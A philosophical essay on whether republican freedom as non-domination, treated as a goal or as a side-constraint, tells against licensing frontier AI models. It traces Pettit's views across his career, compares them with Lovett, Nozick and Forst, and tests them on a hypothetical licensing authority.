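# Non-domination as a goal or a side-constraint in judging AI licensing

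## What domination is and what an AI licence does

In political philosophy, republicanism is a family of views about freedom with roots in ancient Rome. Republicans hold that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power over them, even if that person never uses it. They call this condition domination, and they define freedom as non-domination, its secure absence. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived the idea in the late twentieth century, and Pettit has done the most to turn it into a theory of what states should do.

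AI licensing is a legal rule that requires a company to get a public authority's permission before training or releasing certain AI models. It usually targets frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. Some critics argue on republican grounds that an authority able to refuse anyone a licence holds the kind of power that makes people unfree. They think this is enough to reject licensing, whatever the evidence shows.

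### The kindly master and the neglected colony

The standard example of domination is a slave whose kind master mostly leaves him alone, though the law allows the master to whip him on a whim. Isaiah Berlin treated freedom as the absence of interference, and by that measure the slave has a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry points out that, oddly, a slave who gets better at reading his master's moods, and so escapes more interference, would become freer by the same measure. Republicans answer that his life is improving but he is no freer, because the master can still do whatever he likes.

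A second example concerns a colony whose people have no political rights. The imperial power could govern them as harshly as it pleased, but it barely governs them at all. The colonists revolt and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the old one did. Most people think independence has made the colonists freer, though they would be less free if freedom were the absence of interference. In 1769 Joseph Priestley made the same point about the lightly governed American colonies, arguing that the power that could make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

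Both cases rely on intuition. Critics argue that the kindly master troubles us because he might change, so anyone who values non-interference can explain the case by asking for non-interference that is secure. Pettit answers that a slave's risk of a whipping falls if his master becomes a better man or if the law takes away some of the master's power, but only the change in the law makes him less of a slave. This exchange matters for licensing because a regulator with excellent staff and good intentions looks a lot like an improved master.

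In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates another when it has the power to interfere at will, or nearly so. An earlier formula of Pettit's, which Hamilton (2025) adopts in *Digital Domination*, adds that the agent can do so with impunity. To put the idea as a metaphor, Berlin wanted every door in front of a person to stand open. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) also wants there to be no doorkeeper who could shut one.

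Domination is subjection to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the agent uses it. Republicans traditionally called such power arbitrary, meaning that the agent can interfere at will, unchecked by those subject to the power or by effective rules. The word wrongly suggests caprice, though a master can be perfectly predictable. Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled" because it is clearer.

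Republicans narrow the definition in several ways, because read loosely it would cover almost everything. A strong neighbour could break your arm, however gentle he is, and any crowd of strangers could gang up on you. But the neighbour would face prosecution, so he cannot hurt you at will in the relevant sense. The strangers have no common plan and no reason to expect one another's support, so they are not yet an agent with power over you. Pettit calls the strangers' case a mere possibility of domination. It should worry you in proportion to how likely it is, whereas power that somebody already holds is a grievance even if they will probably never use it.

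Pettit also objects most strongly to domination that affects the basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for living well in a given society, such as speaking, associating, moving house or changing jobs. He thinks the law should secure them equally for all. He considers them secure enough when people can pass the "eyeball test", meaning they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

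### How a law can interfere and leave people free

Every law with a penalty interferes with people's choices. A speed limit replaces the option of driving fast with the option of driving fast and paying a fine. Jeremy Bentham concluded that all coercive laws take away some liberty, and people who equate freedom with non-interference tend to agree. Republicans side with the jurist William Blackstone, who thought that well-framed laws create liberty.

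Their argument has two steps. The first is that without law, everyone is at the mercy of whoever is stronger, so a law against assault takes away a power the strong would have over the weak. Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being present. The second step is to show that whoever makes and enforces the law does not become a new master. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. When Bob refuses her a drink, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because he is acting on her instructions and answers to her for it.

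How far can a state resemble Bob? Republicans agree that its power must be under control, and disagree about what control consists of.

In *What counts as arbitrary power?*, the political theorist Frank Lovett (2012) defends a procedural account, on which power is not arbitrary to the extent that effective rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it and everyone concerned knows what they are. He imagines a society in which one group holds most of the power. The other groups cannot dislodge it, so they ask only for written rules setting out its privileges and independent judges to enforce them. The powerful group agrees because the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett holds that domination has decreased, even though the weaker groups had no say in the rules.

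That view has the uncomfortable consequence that even a regime like Jim Crow might stop dominating people if it kept strictly to explicit rules. Lovett at one stage accepted this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry. Such a regime would still be oppressive, but some other concept would have to explain why. Lovett's more recent, broader view is that many kinds of public constraint on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices reduce domination.

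Pettit focuses instead on who controls the state's power. That power is not arbitrary if the people subject to it share equally in directing it. They can do so by electing legislators, contesting decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, and holding officials to constitutional limits. He also proposes a test for this. When a decision goes against you, such as one to build a prison near your house, the system should give you good reason to regard it as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile or indifferent will.

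Neither account forbids discretion. The US Congress leaves much to the judgement of the Federal Reserve, and republicans need not call this domination so long as the bank answers to a public understanding of its purpose and the means it may use. Pettit would rather have specialised bodies, including those that run elections or set interest rates, appointed under rules of transparency and accountability than elected. A body that licensed AI models would seem to belong in the same group.

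However, openness alone is not enough. *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) describes a dictator who explains to his subjects when, how and why he will interfere with them. His explanations help them understand him but give them no more control over him.

Lovett's and Pettit's accounts could lead to different judgements of a real licensing scheme. Suppose the largest AI companies write a set of safety tests, a government adopts them without debate, and officials apply them to the letter. On Lovett's 2012 account, the officials have little arbitrary power, but on Pettit's there is a good deal of it in the arrangement, because smaller developers and the public had no share in deciding the tests.

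### Private and public domination

The Romans had separate words for the power of a master, *dominium*, and the power of a ruler, *imperium*, and modern republicans keep the distinction. Private domination is by other people, firms or groups, and public domination is by the state. Pettit's example of private domination is an employer who could sack a worker for speaking out about politics but indulgently lets the worker speak.

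Private domination and domination by the state are linked, because the usual remedy for the first is law, and a state strong enough to break the power of employers or husbands is also strong enough to dominate everyone. Republicans have worried about this for centuries, and their answer has been to divide and check the state's power rather than do without it.

Writers on AI have found both kinds. Hamilton argues that companies whose algorithms select what people see have unaccountable influence over how those people think and behave. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, complains that a few laboratories set the terms on which everyone else uses their models, and adds that "Benevolent dictatorship is still dictatorship." Stanger is equally critical of the US government's review of new models, which relies on a classified process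 and offers no appeal. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the fast.ai site, combines the two worries by arguing that people with full access to a powerful model have far more power than those who use it through a restricted service, and that regulating frontier AI would leave very few people with full access.

So it isn't obvious whether someone who cares about non-domination should support licensing. A licence gives the state more power, and it might either restrain the companies or entrench them.

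### A goal and a side-constraint

Suppose five farm workers live on the land of a man who can evict them whenever he likes. An official could end the landowner's power by prosecuting him, but the only witness is about to leave the country. To keep her from leaving, the official would have to detain her for as long as he chose, without court review. May the official dominate the witness to free the five workers from domination?

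If non-domination is a goal, we should bring about as much of it as possible, counting everyone's share. The official then has a strong reason to go ahead, since one person would be dominated instead of five. He should look for a gentler way first, and consider how heavy each person's domination would be and what precedent he would set. But the fact that he would be the one dominating someone does not rule out going ahead. Lovett's book *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* proposes a goal of this kind, treating domination as a great evil to minimise. BIEN, a network of people who study basic income, quotes the book's criterion that a just society's basic structure keeps the expected total of domination among present and future members as low as possible, counting each member's domination equally.

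A side-constraint, a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, is a limit an agent must not cross, even to prevent others from crossing it more often. If non-domination is a side-constraint, the official must let the witness go. The five workers will remain under the landowner's power, which is a great pity, but the landowner, not the official, dominates them. The philosopher Rainer Forst has suggested a reading along these lines.

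Someone who treats non-domination as a goal and someone who treats it as a constraint differ over whether the five workers' freedom could ever justify what the official would do to the witness. They can still agree about every fact in this story, and that domination is a serious evil.

### What a licensing authority could do

A licensing authority for frontier AI would have to define which models it covers, and a common proposal is a threshold of computing power. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a US bill that would cover any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The authority could then demand tests of whether a model helps people hack into computers or make pathogens, for example. It could refuse permission, a power US senators were negotiating over, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block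 unsafe models* (2026). It could also withdraw permission later. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a similar power, which would let the homeland security department order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The authority could inspect a company's premises, records and models, or leave some of that work to outsiders. The proposed FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent verifiers, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

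In Pettit's terms, these powers interfere in different ways. A refusal removes an option. A demand for tests replaces the option of simply releasing a model with the slower, more expensive option of testing it first. An inspection may leave a company's options unchanged, but it makes the threat of a later refusal more credible. The threshold deserves the most attention because it determines who is subject to the other powers. An authority that could lower the threshold whenever it wished would have power even over people who had never heard of the authority.

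In a hypothetical case, a legislature sets up a Model Licensing Authority, and the government appoints its five commissioners for fixed terms. Anyone who wants to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations needs one licence to start training and another to release the model. The Authority can demand tests, carry out inspections, and refuse or withdraw licences. In its first three years, forty developers apply for licences and all forty get them.

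The Authority could take two forms:

- **The discretionary Authority** may refuse or withdraw a licence whenever the commissioners judge the risk unacceptable. It may also move the threshold as it sees fit. It owes nobody reasons, and there is no appeal.
- **The bound Authority** has the same powers, but can use them only on criteria that the legislature has debated and published. It must decide within ninety days and give written reasons. Applicants and members of the public can challenge it in court, and only the legislature can move the threshold.

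Real arrangements can resemble the discretionary form. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), describes American practice as licensing without a statute or public rules. Nonzero's *Trump's Time Release AI Power Grab* favours the idea of licences but objects to the use of such power with little explanation. Existing law may limit this discretion. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of how American courts might treat model licensing, concludes that due process would require the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models.

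### The republican objection, and what could answer it

The objection to the Authority is strongest when it grants that the commissioners are wise and well-meaning. Nobody may build or release a frontier model without their permission, which they have so far always given. But a developer who depends on their permission is still in the position of a slave with a kindly master, and so, indirectly, is everyone who relies on what that developer makes. The wrong lies in the commissioners' having this power, so neither wiser commissioners nor any number of prevented accidents can put it right.

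One of Pettit's own examples seems to help the objector. A council hires life-savers to watch over a beach, and they rescue swimmers according to a set of plans. Pettit writes that if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate the beachgoers. Their purpose would still be to save lives, but that would not remove the domination.

The important word there is "unlimited". It fits the discretionary Authority, which fails on both Lovett's account and Pettit's even though it approved all forty applications. It does not obviously fit the bound Authority. A critic of that body has to show that its power is still uncontrolled despite the published criteria and the courts. Its ability to refuse is not enough to show this, since Bob can refuse Andrea without dominating her.

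Training a frontier model fits Pettit's account of a basic liberty poorly. He requires basic liberties to be choices that anyone can exercise however many others are doing so, and the chips and electricity for a frontier model are too scarce for that. Most applicants will also be companies, and Pettit is willing to assume that the domination of a collective matters only for its effect on individuals. The objector has a stronger case on behalf of researchers who want to publish their work and the public who will use the models, because speech and access to information are much closer to the core basic liberties. Even then, Pettit protects particular exercises of a basic liberty only so far as they are consistent with the basic liberties of others. Whether releasing a given model meets that condition depends partly on what the model enables people to do.

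An objection is outcome-independent if it would stand whatever the consequences, but the label needs to specify which consequences. A republican can reasonably refuse to trade freedom for economic growth, and growth forecasts would then not affect the objection. But if the evidence showed that, without a licence, three companies would gain uncontrolled power over the speech and livelihoods of millions, it would be evidence about domination, which is what the objector cares about.

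If non-domination is a goal, such evidence can defeat the objection, and anyone who raises it should compare how much domination there would be with and without the Authority. If non-domination is a side-constraint, that comparison is irrelevant. A legislature that established that the Authority would dominate people would have to abandon or redesign it, even if the companies' power would be far worse. It would still need evidence on one question, whether the Authority's power was uncontrolled. Legislators who misjudge which objection they face will either spend a year on studies that cannot help them or reject a law that would have left people freer. The objector has taken his idea of domination largely from Pettit, who treats non-domination as something the state should promote.

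## Establishing what Pettit holds

Pettit has written about republican freedom for more than thirty-five years. In his early work, he wanted the state to maximise it. In his recent work, he wants the state to give everyone enough of it, and he treats the state's own power over citizens as a separate question. Someone who cites him for or against licensing could be relying on any of these views, so this section discusses his texts in chronological order.

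### Dominion and the courts

In *Not Just Deserts* (1990), the criminologist John Braithwaite and Pettit argue that police, courts and prisons should all serve one goal, which they call dominion. Dominion is very close to what Pettit later called non-domination, but with more emphasis on public safeguards that let everyone see that nobody has uncontrolled power over them. Braithwaite and Pettit were arguing mainly against retributivists, who think the point of punishment is to give offenders what they deserve.

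In *Republican Criminology and Victim Advocacy*, Braithwaite and Pettit (1994) say they want dominion "maximally promoted overall" in society at large. They call the theory consequentialist, meaning that it judges institutions by how much good they bring about. They hold that crime reduces people's dominion, and that giving a lot of power to police, judges and prison officers can reduce it too.

Braithwaite and Pettit treated dominion as a goal even when this was awkward. Scheingold, Olson and Pershing had studied groups of crime victims in Washington State who campaigned successfully for a harsher law. As republicans who admired active citizens and particularly wanted to restore victims' dominion, Braithwaite and Pettit seemed bound to applaud the campaign, though they deplored its results. They replied that dominion was the only end, and that a social movement is good or bad according to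 its total contribution to dominion. They compared the campaign to neo-fascist groups in Europe. They granted that joining one might add something to the dominion of an unemployed young man, but said that Turkish residents living in terror lost far more. Here they judge by the sum of gains and losses across different people, as anyone who treated freedom as a goal would.

A familiar objection to goals of this kind is that they could justify a sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot. Utilitarians may have to approve of him. Braithwaite and Pettit think republicans need not, because once people even suspect that officials may do such things, nobody is visibly assured of being safe from them, and everyone's dominion suffers. Their critics doubted that average citizens worry about what the state does to outcasts. Braithwaite and Pettit answered that plenty of Australians had felt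 acutely insecure about what the state might do to them, including young people, black Australians, gay Australians until not long before, and Australians of German or Japanese descent during the war.

That reply depends heavily on suspicion, but a sheriff who was certain to keep his secret would alarm nobody. Pettit's later work contains a better answer, because he now holds that one agent can dominate another without the other knowing. A sheriff who can frame people at will already dominates them, and the state has reason to remove that ability whether or not anyone has noticed it.

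In *Desert and the Three Rs* (1993), Ashworth and von Hirsch argued that the aim of promoting dominion puts no principled limit on how severely courts may punish. Most people think they will never be convicted of anything, they argued, so savage sentences for others might make them feel safer on balance. Pettit and Braithwaite replied in *The Three Rs of Republican Sentencing* (1994) that every citizen is a potential convict. If a court could imprison an offender indefinitely, or make him serve his victim for as long as it chose, anyone might end up wholly at somebody's mercy. Even people who were never convicted would be unfree, just as people under a benign dictator are unfree although he is unlikely to interfere with most of them. On this view, courts therefore have no "licence-to-optimise", and sentences have strict upper limits.

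Those limits must look a lot like side-constraints to a judge, who may not exceed them however much good she thinks a longer sentence would do. But Pettit and Braithwaite derive the limits from the goal, and they let the goal override other parts of the system. Courts should repair the damage a crime has done to dominion only if the repair doesn't take away more dominion than it restores. They say the state should stop treating a kind of conduct as a crime if every available response would reduce dominion more than the conduct does.

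### What *Republicanism* asks of the state

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit extended the idea from criminal justice to the state as a whole. The third chapter is about non-domination as a political ideal, and pages 97 to 102 cover the choice between promoting a value (treating it as a goal) and honouring it (treating it as a side-constraint).

Pettit holds that non-domination is a value the state should promote rather than a constraint it should honour. He gives two grounds in the book's point-by-point summary, published in Italian translation as *Sommario per punti* (2000). He says that this view is more natural, and that republicans have generally presented non-domination this way because their tradition is fundamentally consequentialist.

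Neither ground would persuade someone who disagreed. A follower of Kant may not find the same things natural, and Pettit himself departs from the tradition where he thinks it was wrong, above all in its habit of reserving freedom for men of property. The same summary contains better reasons. If the state maximises non-domination, people live with less insecurity, they don't have to keep placating the powerful, and nobody ranks as their social superior. A state maximising non-interference could ignore these benefits. Pettit therefore calls non-domination a primary good, John Rawls's term for something that people have reason to want whatever else they want. He adds that individuals would do badly at securing it alone and do better to pursue it together through the state.

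These are good reasons for giving the state the goal of reducing domination, and not just a duty to avoid dominating people itself. But they don't show that the state may pursue that goal without limits. A police force has the goal of reducing crime, and most people think it also has a duty not to torture suspects, even when torture would reduce crime.

Pettit acknowledges that promoting non-domination might mean violating someone's liberty. He takes up Montesquieu's remark that the practice of the freest peoples suggests there are times to draw a veil over liberty for a moment, as the ancients covered the statues of their gods. Montesquieu was discussing measures such as the English bill of attainder, by which Parliament could condemn a named person without a trial, and he described them as violating one person's liberty to keep everyone's. An official who detained a witness to free five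 farm workers would be doing much the same.

Pettit accepts that promoting freedom may sometimes call for acts that offend our moral feelings. But in a passage quoted by Carla Saenz (2008) in *Republicanism: An Unattractive Version of Liberalism*, he writes that if promoting non-domination required arrangements that were "intuitively repulsive to our moral sense", we might well doubt that it was an adequate political ideal. If we were still sure that it was, he says, we might doubt that the state should promote it rather than honour it.

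He doesn't expect things to come to that, and he relies on Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. In this method, you compare a general principle with your considered judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Pettit argues that republicanism passes this test, because when we work out in detail what a state devoted to non-domination would do, we find that we can endorse it on reflection. Saenz disagrees, and thinks the theory's consequentialism makes its other faults worse.

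In this passage, Pettit holds that non-domination is a goal to promote, but he also says what would change his mind. Someone who still thought, after careful reflection, that a state must never dominate one person to free several others would be using Pettit's own method against his conclusion. But they couldn't cite him as an authority for their view, because he applied the same method and reached the opposite conclusion.

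He held much the same position in 2010 in *On the Promotion of Liberty*, a reply in Cato Unbound to the philosophers Jason Brennan and David Schmidtz. They had argued that nobody can tell without evidence whether governments should promote liberty. Pettit agrees that we need evidence to find out which policies are feasible, but says we also need a standard for choosing among them. His standard is non-domination, and he describes the central question of his research as what it would mean for a constitution and a state to promote it. He still requires that people find the implications of any such value palatable, at least on reflection.

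He also gives a practical reason for relying on so few values. Citizens arguing about policy need considerations that nobody will dismiss as irrelevant, and the more considerations they bring in, the less obvious it is that everyone should care about each of them. This supports having one central value, as Braithwaite and Pettit did in 1990. It doesn't show that the state should promote that value rather than honour it, because a single side-constraint would keep public debate just as simple.

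### What the state is supposed to maximise

Pettit holds that non-domination can increase in intensity, when people become better protected against arbitrary interference, or in extent, when they have a wider range of undominated choices. A government could spend money on courts that make existing rights more secure, or on roads and schools that give people more ways to use those rights. Pettit gives priority to intensity.

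He also claims that a state can't maximise intensity without equalising it. With most goods, including non-interference, the largest total may come from a very uneven distribution. But how safe I am from other people depends on how my power compares with theirs, so a law that gives more power to people who are already secure will usually make somebody else less secure. Pettit doesn't think the same holds for material resources, so he doesn't ask for those to be equal.

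Pettit can be a maximiser and still sound like an egalitarian because he predicts, without adding a separate principle of fairness, that anyone who tries to produce as much non-domination as possible will end up spreading it evenly. This prediction could fail in particular cases.

### How institutions make people free

Pettit thinks that people's freedom from domination consists in having the right institutions around them. He compares laws to antibodies because having antibodies in the blood is what being immune consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark in *Republicanism* that people are free in this sense "from the moment that the institutions are in place". The word "promote" suggests a looser relation, a cause followed by an effect, as when a government subsidises insulation and people's heating bills fall a few winters later.

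In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit repeats the claim and adds that the laws have this effect even if they never change what anybody thinks or feels. A husband who has lost his legal power over his wife no longer dominates her through it, even if she has never heard about the reform. Pettit allows that laws may be more effective where people know about and approve of them.

This changes at least the evidence we need to judge whether the goal is met. To find out whether the bound Authority dominates AI developers, we would look at whether the courts can really overrule it and whether developers can afford to go to court. We wouldn't have to count unfair refusals over ten years, and a low count might only mean that the commissioners had been kind.

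The claim also rules out some ways of promoting freedom. A ruler can't use a decree to free his subjects from domination while he keeps the power to revoke it whenever he likes.

But it doesn't turn the goal into a side-constraint. A state still has to choose among institutions, because some protect more people than others, or protect them better. Institutions also have causal effects on who gains power later. A right of appeal protects a small developer as soon as the courts will enforce it. The cost of applying for licences, though, might drive that developer out of business and leave three large companies in control of the market, and those companies might then dominate everyone else.

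### Adequate and equal security

Pettit says that *Domination and Subordination* draws mainly on *Republicanism* and two later books, *On the People's Terms* (2012) and *Just Freedom* (2014). By 2026 he describes a free person as someone whose basic liberties are adequately secure, and as secure as everyone else's. He judges what is adequate by the eyeball test, which is whether people can look one another in the eye.

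The test is whether people have reason to be afraid, not whether they feel afraid. A timid person may fear everyone though nobody dominates him, and a defiant slave is still dominated even if he fears nothing. People can also pass the test without perfect security. Pettit thinks they may not need protection against interference that carries only trivial penalties, and that the prospect of disgrace may be enough to stop the rich from using some of their powers. But he thinks laws against interference may not be enough, and that the state should also provide welfare. Someone with no income can't do much with her liberties, and an employer may exploit her need to get her to sign a contract that leaves her at his mercy.

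This sounds more like making sure that everyone reaches a certain level than like maximising. Suppose we could score each person's security out of ten, and a six was enough to pass the eyeball test. In a town of a hundred people, one set of laws gives ninety-five of them a nine and the other five a two, for a total of 865. Another set gives everyone a seven, for a total of 700. Someone who wanted the largest total would choose the unequal laws. The Pettit of 2026 would choose the equal ones, because the unequal ones leave five people unable to look their neighbours in the eye.

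In 1997, Pettit would probably have made the same choice, but for a different reason. He would have doubted that the figures were possible, since he expected non-domination to be most intense when it was shared equally. His earlier and later views give different answers here only if that expectation is wrong.

They might also differ at the top of the scale. If a reform could raise everyone from seven to eight, a maximiser would want it, while someone who cared only about adequacy would be indifferent. Pettit's position in 2026 falls somewhere in between. He says any domination reduces a person's freedom in some measure, and domination of a single choice may always be bad as far as it goes. But he thinks it is clearly objectionable only when it threatens the basic liberties and leaves people too insecure to face one another as equals. A state with limited money should presumably bring everyone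 up to six before it tries to raise anyone to eight.

Pettit probably still treats freedom as a goal. The eyeball test describes the level of freedom everyone should have. It doesn't settle whether the state may push one person below that level to lift five others above it, which a goal could allow but a side-constraint would forbid. In 2026 Pettit gives no rule for cases where the state can't bring everyone up to the level. He might want as many people as possible to reach it, or want the state to help the worst-off first, and either would be a goal. He doesn't say that the state must never push anyone below it.

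Pettit's remarks about complaints also suggest that he treats non-domination as a goal. He thinks a citizen who is dominated by another can complain to the state even if the state did nothing to cause it, because the state is a bystander that could put things right. He warns against looking for culprits when the job is to rebuild institutions. A theory built on side-constraints would start from what each agent itself does, and would apply much less to bystanders.

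The eyeball test is also consistent with the early work. In the 1994 article where Pettit and Braithwaite called themselves consequentialist about maximising dominion, they were already writing about looking others in the eye without fear or deference. According to Prospect's article on *Just Freedom*, Pettit was still looking in 2014 for the policies most likely to promote republican freedom. In *Freedom as non-domination*, McBride (2015) discusses both later books and describes Pettit's outlook as a "freedom-centred consequentialism", which McBride would rather do without. Pettit was still calling his perspective consequentialist in the 2020s, against Forst's criticism of it.

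### Justice and legitimacy

The other development concerns domination by the state. *On the People's Terms* treats social justice and political legitimacy in separate chapters. For Pettit, social justice is about relations among citizens, and requires the law to protect tenants from landlords and workers from employers. Legitimacy is about citizens' relation to the state, which they must share equally in controlling.

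In 2026 Pettit describes three powers that would make a state a master: the power to stop its citizens from leaving, the power to single out individuals without having to treat like cases alike, and the power to impose whatever laws it wished, even if it had to treat everyone alike. Citizens can prevent the first with a constitutional right to leave, and the second with the rule of law and independent judges. To control which laws the state makes, they need elections and the chance to contest decisions. The discretionary Authority fails badly on the last two. It could refuse one developer what it had allowed an identical rival, and it could move the threshold for everyone overnight.

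On Pettit's later view, a state cannot make up for such powers by doing well on social justice. Suppose an occupying army frees tenants from landlords and wives from husbands more thoroughly than any local government ever had, but takes no instructions from the people it rules. In the 1990s, Braithwaite and Pettit would have weighed the gains and losses together, and might have concluded that the occupation was an improvement. Pettit's later view implies that the occupiers have made the country more just but are still illegitimate.

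Pettit had gone some way towards this in *Republicanism*. He wrote that constitutional and democratic controls would be necessary even if people were as virtuous as angels. He also gave his own list of republican policies lower priority than a democracy in which anyone can contest what the government does. He regarded the list as a sketch of what such a democracy would probably accept.

Legitimacy therefore matters separately from justice, because a state can't answer complaints about its uncontrolled power by pointing to the private domination it has ended. This doesn't show that legitimacy is a side-constraint. Lovett and Pettit (2009), in *Neorepublicanism*, describe a free state as one that tries to promote its citizens' freedom without dominating them itself, and "without" could introduce either a limit or a further goal. Suppose a government could stop a coup that would abolish every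 court only by holding the plotters for a week with no right to a hearing. A side-constraint against domination by the state would forbid this. Someone aiming to keep the state under as much popular control as possible might allow it. Pettit's distinction between justice and legitimacy doesn't settle which view is right, and he doesn't say how much private domination, if any, would justify a small loss of legitimacy.

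### Lovett's simpler goal

Lovett's view is easier to classify, because he defines justice as minimizing the expected total of domination. His criterion includes no eyeball test and no separate provision for legitimacy.

Lovett and Pettit could therefore disagree about policy even though both treat freedom as a goal. Suppose one law would leave ten people in something close to slavery, and another would leave ten thousand people slightly exposed to the whims of a licensing office, but without reason to fear it. Lovett would have to compare the total domination under each law, and might find more under the second. Pettit would prefer the second law, because only the ten people fail the eyeball test.

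Minimising domination also differs slightly from maximising non-domination. A hermit adds nothing to Lovett's total of domination, so a government could in principle lower that total by keeping people apart. Pettit regards non-domination as a social good that exists only among people who deal with one another. A hermit escapes domination but lacks the security Pettit wants the state to provide, that of living among others who can't push him around.

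### What each period supports

From 1990 to 1994, Pettit supports the goal reading in its plainest form. He and Braithwaite aim to maximize dominion, and they weigh one group's losses against another's gains. They justify even strict limits on sentencing on the grounds that they promote dominion.

From 1997 to 2010, Pettit still treats non-domination as a goal to promote. *Republicanism* is the best text to cite because in it he considers and rejects treating non-domination as a side-constraint. But he would reconsider if promoting non-domination turned out to require something that we found repulsive on reflection.

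The goal reading is still the better one for Pettit's work from 2012 to 2026, though it has less direct support because *Domination and Subordination* doesn't take up the choice between promoting and honouring. He now wants the state to promote adequate and equal security for each person, so a high total can't excuse leaving some people without it. If a legislator defended the discretionary Authority only by showing that it reduced the power of AI companies, and her figures were right, she would have satisfied Braithwaite and Pettit in 1990 but not Pettit in 2026, because he would also want to know who controlled the Authority.

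No period of Pettit's work supports the claim that non-domination is a side-constraint that holds even when respecting it would lead to more domination. Critics of licensing who make that claim need an argument that Pettit doesn't supply.

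## Judging the case for treating non-domination as a constraint

Critics who want to treat non-domination as a constraint usually cite Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick was a libertarian defending rights to life, liberty and property, so his argument needs some adapting to apply to domination.

### Nozick on using one person for another's sake

Nozick's book opens with the claim that individuals have rights, and that there are things nobody may do to them. He rejected the view that we should therefore minimise the total number of rights violations. He called that view a "utilitarianism of rights", because it replaces happiness with respect for rights and then maximises in the usual way.

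The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of a bystander who can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing an innocent fourth person. A utilitarian of rights would tell the bystander to kill the fourth person, but Nozick would forbid it.

Nozick's reason is that people are separate. You may sit through an hour at the dentist's to spare yourself a month of toothache, because you are the one who gains. Nozick argued that a society can't justify imposing a loss on one member for the sake of a larger gain to the rest in the same way, because no larger being suffers the loss and then enjoys the gain. If an official detains a witness to free five farm workers from their landlord, the witness bears the loss and the workers benefit. She has only one life, and Nozick thinks that using her in this way fails to respect that fact.

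As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone can add up gains and losses across people without believing in a giant social being. She may think that suffering is worth preventing, whoever suffers, and that the trip to the dentist is just the special case involving one person. Nozick therefore needs a further premise, that gains and losses add up within a life but not between lives. Even with that premise, he would show only that the official lacks a justification for detaining the witness, because the workers' gains can't outweigh her loss. He would still have to show that detaining her would wrong her, which is what a right is supposed to establish.

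*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) similarly complains that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". One can accept that the witness has a claim that simple addition ignores and still think the claim has a limit. Perhaps the official may detain her to free five thousand workers, though not to free five.

Many critics find a constraint against domination paradoxical, because it can make it wrong to choose less of a serious evil. This objection assumes that acts of a certain kind are wrong because of their bad results, and that bad results add up across people. Nozick denies both assumptions, so critics have to defend them before they can use the paradox against him. On his account, the constraint gives each of us a standing that such calculations can't override. Without it, the official could rightly detain the witness whenever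 that would reduce domination overall, and everybody would be available for the same use.

This is a good answer to the paradox, but it should make a republican uneasy. The five farm workers have the same full moral standing, yet their landlord can evict them tomorrow. Republicans object even to a kindly master because his moral restraint is a poor substitute for legal protection. They can hardly be content with a principle that declares the five workers inviolable but leaves them in their landlord's power.

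A constraint against domination also has to take a different form from Nozick's constraints. His mostly forbid acts, such as killing, hitting and stealing, whereas domination is a power. If the commissioners of the discretionary Authority have violated a constraint, they did so by taking up their powers, and they continue to violate it for as long as they keep them. The legislature violated it by passing the law. A republican constraint must therefore forbid creating or holding uncontrolled power, as well as using it.

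The difference matters when compensation is offered. In one chapter, Nozick allows people to cross others' boundaries without consent if they fully compensate them, though he later returns to a stricter view. Under the looser rule, the Authority could refuse a licence and pay the developer for the loss. No republican could accept this as a cure for domination, because a master who paid his slave well for every restriction would still dominate him.

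An objector who adopts all of Nozick's argument also accepts his minimal state, which does little beyond protecting persons, property and contracts. That would rule out much of the welfare provision that Pettit thinks people need to avoid domination by employers. A republican would do better to base the constraint on domination itself.

### Forst's right to justification

The German philosopher Rainer Forst (2013), in *A Kantian Republican Conception of Justice as Nondomination*, holds that people should be subject only to rules and arrangements that can be properly justified to them as free and equal agents. He calls the view Kantian because it treats people as both making the law and being subject to it.

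Forst holds that an authority must give people its reasons for how it treats them, and that they share in deciding whether those reasons are adequate. Its private belief that it could defend the treatment isn't enough. Nobody may claim for himself what he denies to others, or present his own interests as everyone's. The reasons must also be ones that everyone affected could share, given their own legitimate interests. His test is whether anyone could reasonably reject the law, which doesn't require consensus. He also gives the worst-off a qualified veto over economic arrangements that violate their standing as equals.

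The discretionary Authority fails this test because it owes nobody reasons. Forst's *Noumenal Alienation* describes a kind of alienation in which people deny others equal standing as a moral or political authority. Refusing a licence without explanation comes close to that, even if the refusal is wise. The bound Authority does much better, though it could still fail if, say, a large company had persuaded the legislature to set the threshold just above its own model and just below its rival's. But a developer can't defeat the scheme simply by objecting, because the people a dangerous model might harm also have a right to justification. She would have to explain to them why she should be free to release her model unchecked.

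Forst calls this right categorical and finds it hard to imagine a value that could trump it. He doubts that a consequentialist can explain such a right, since anyone who treats respect as a good must allow that other goods may sometimes outweigh it.

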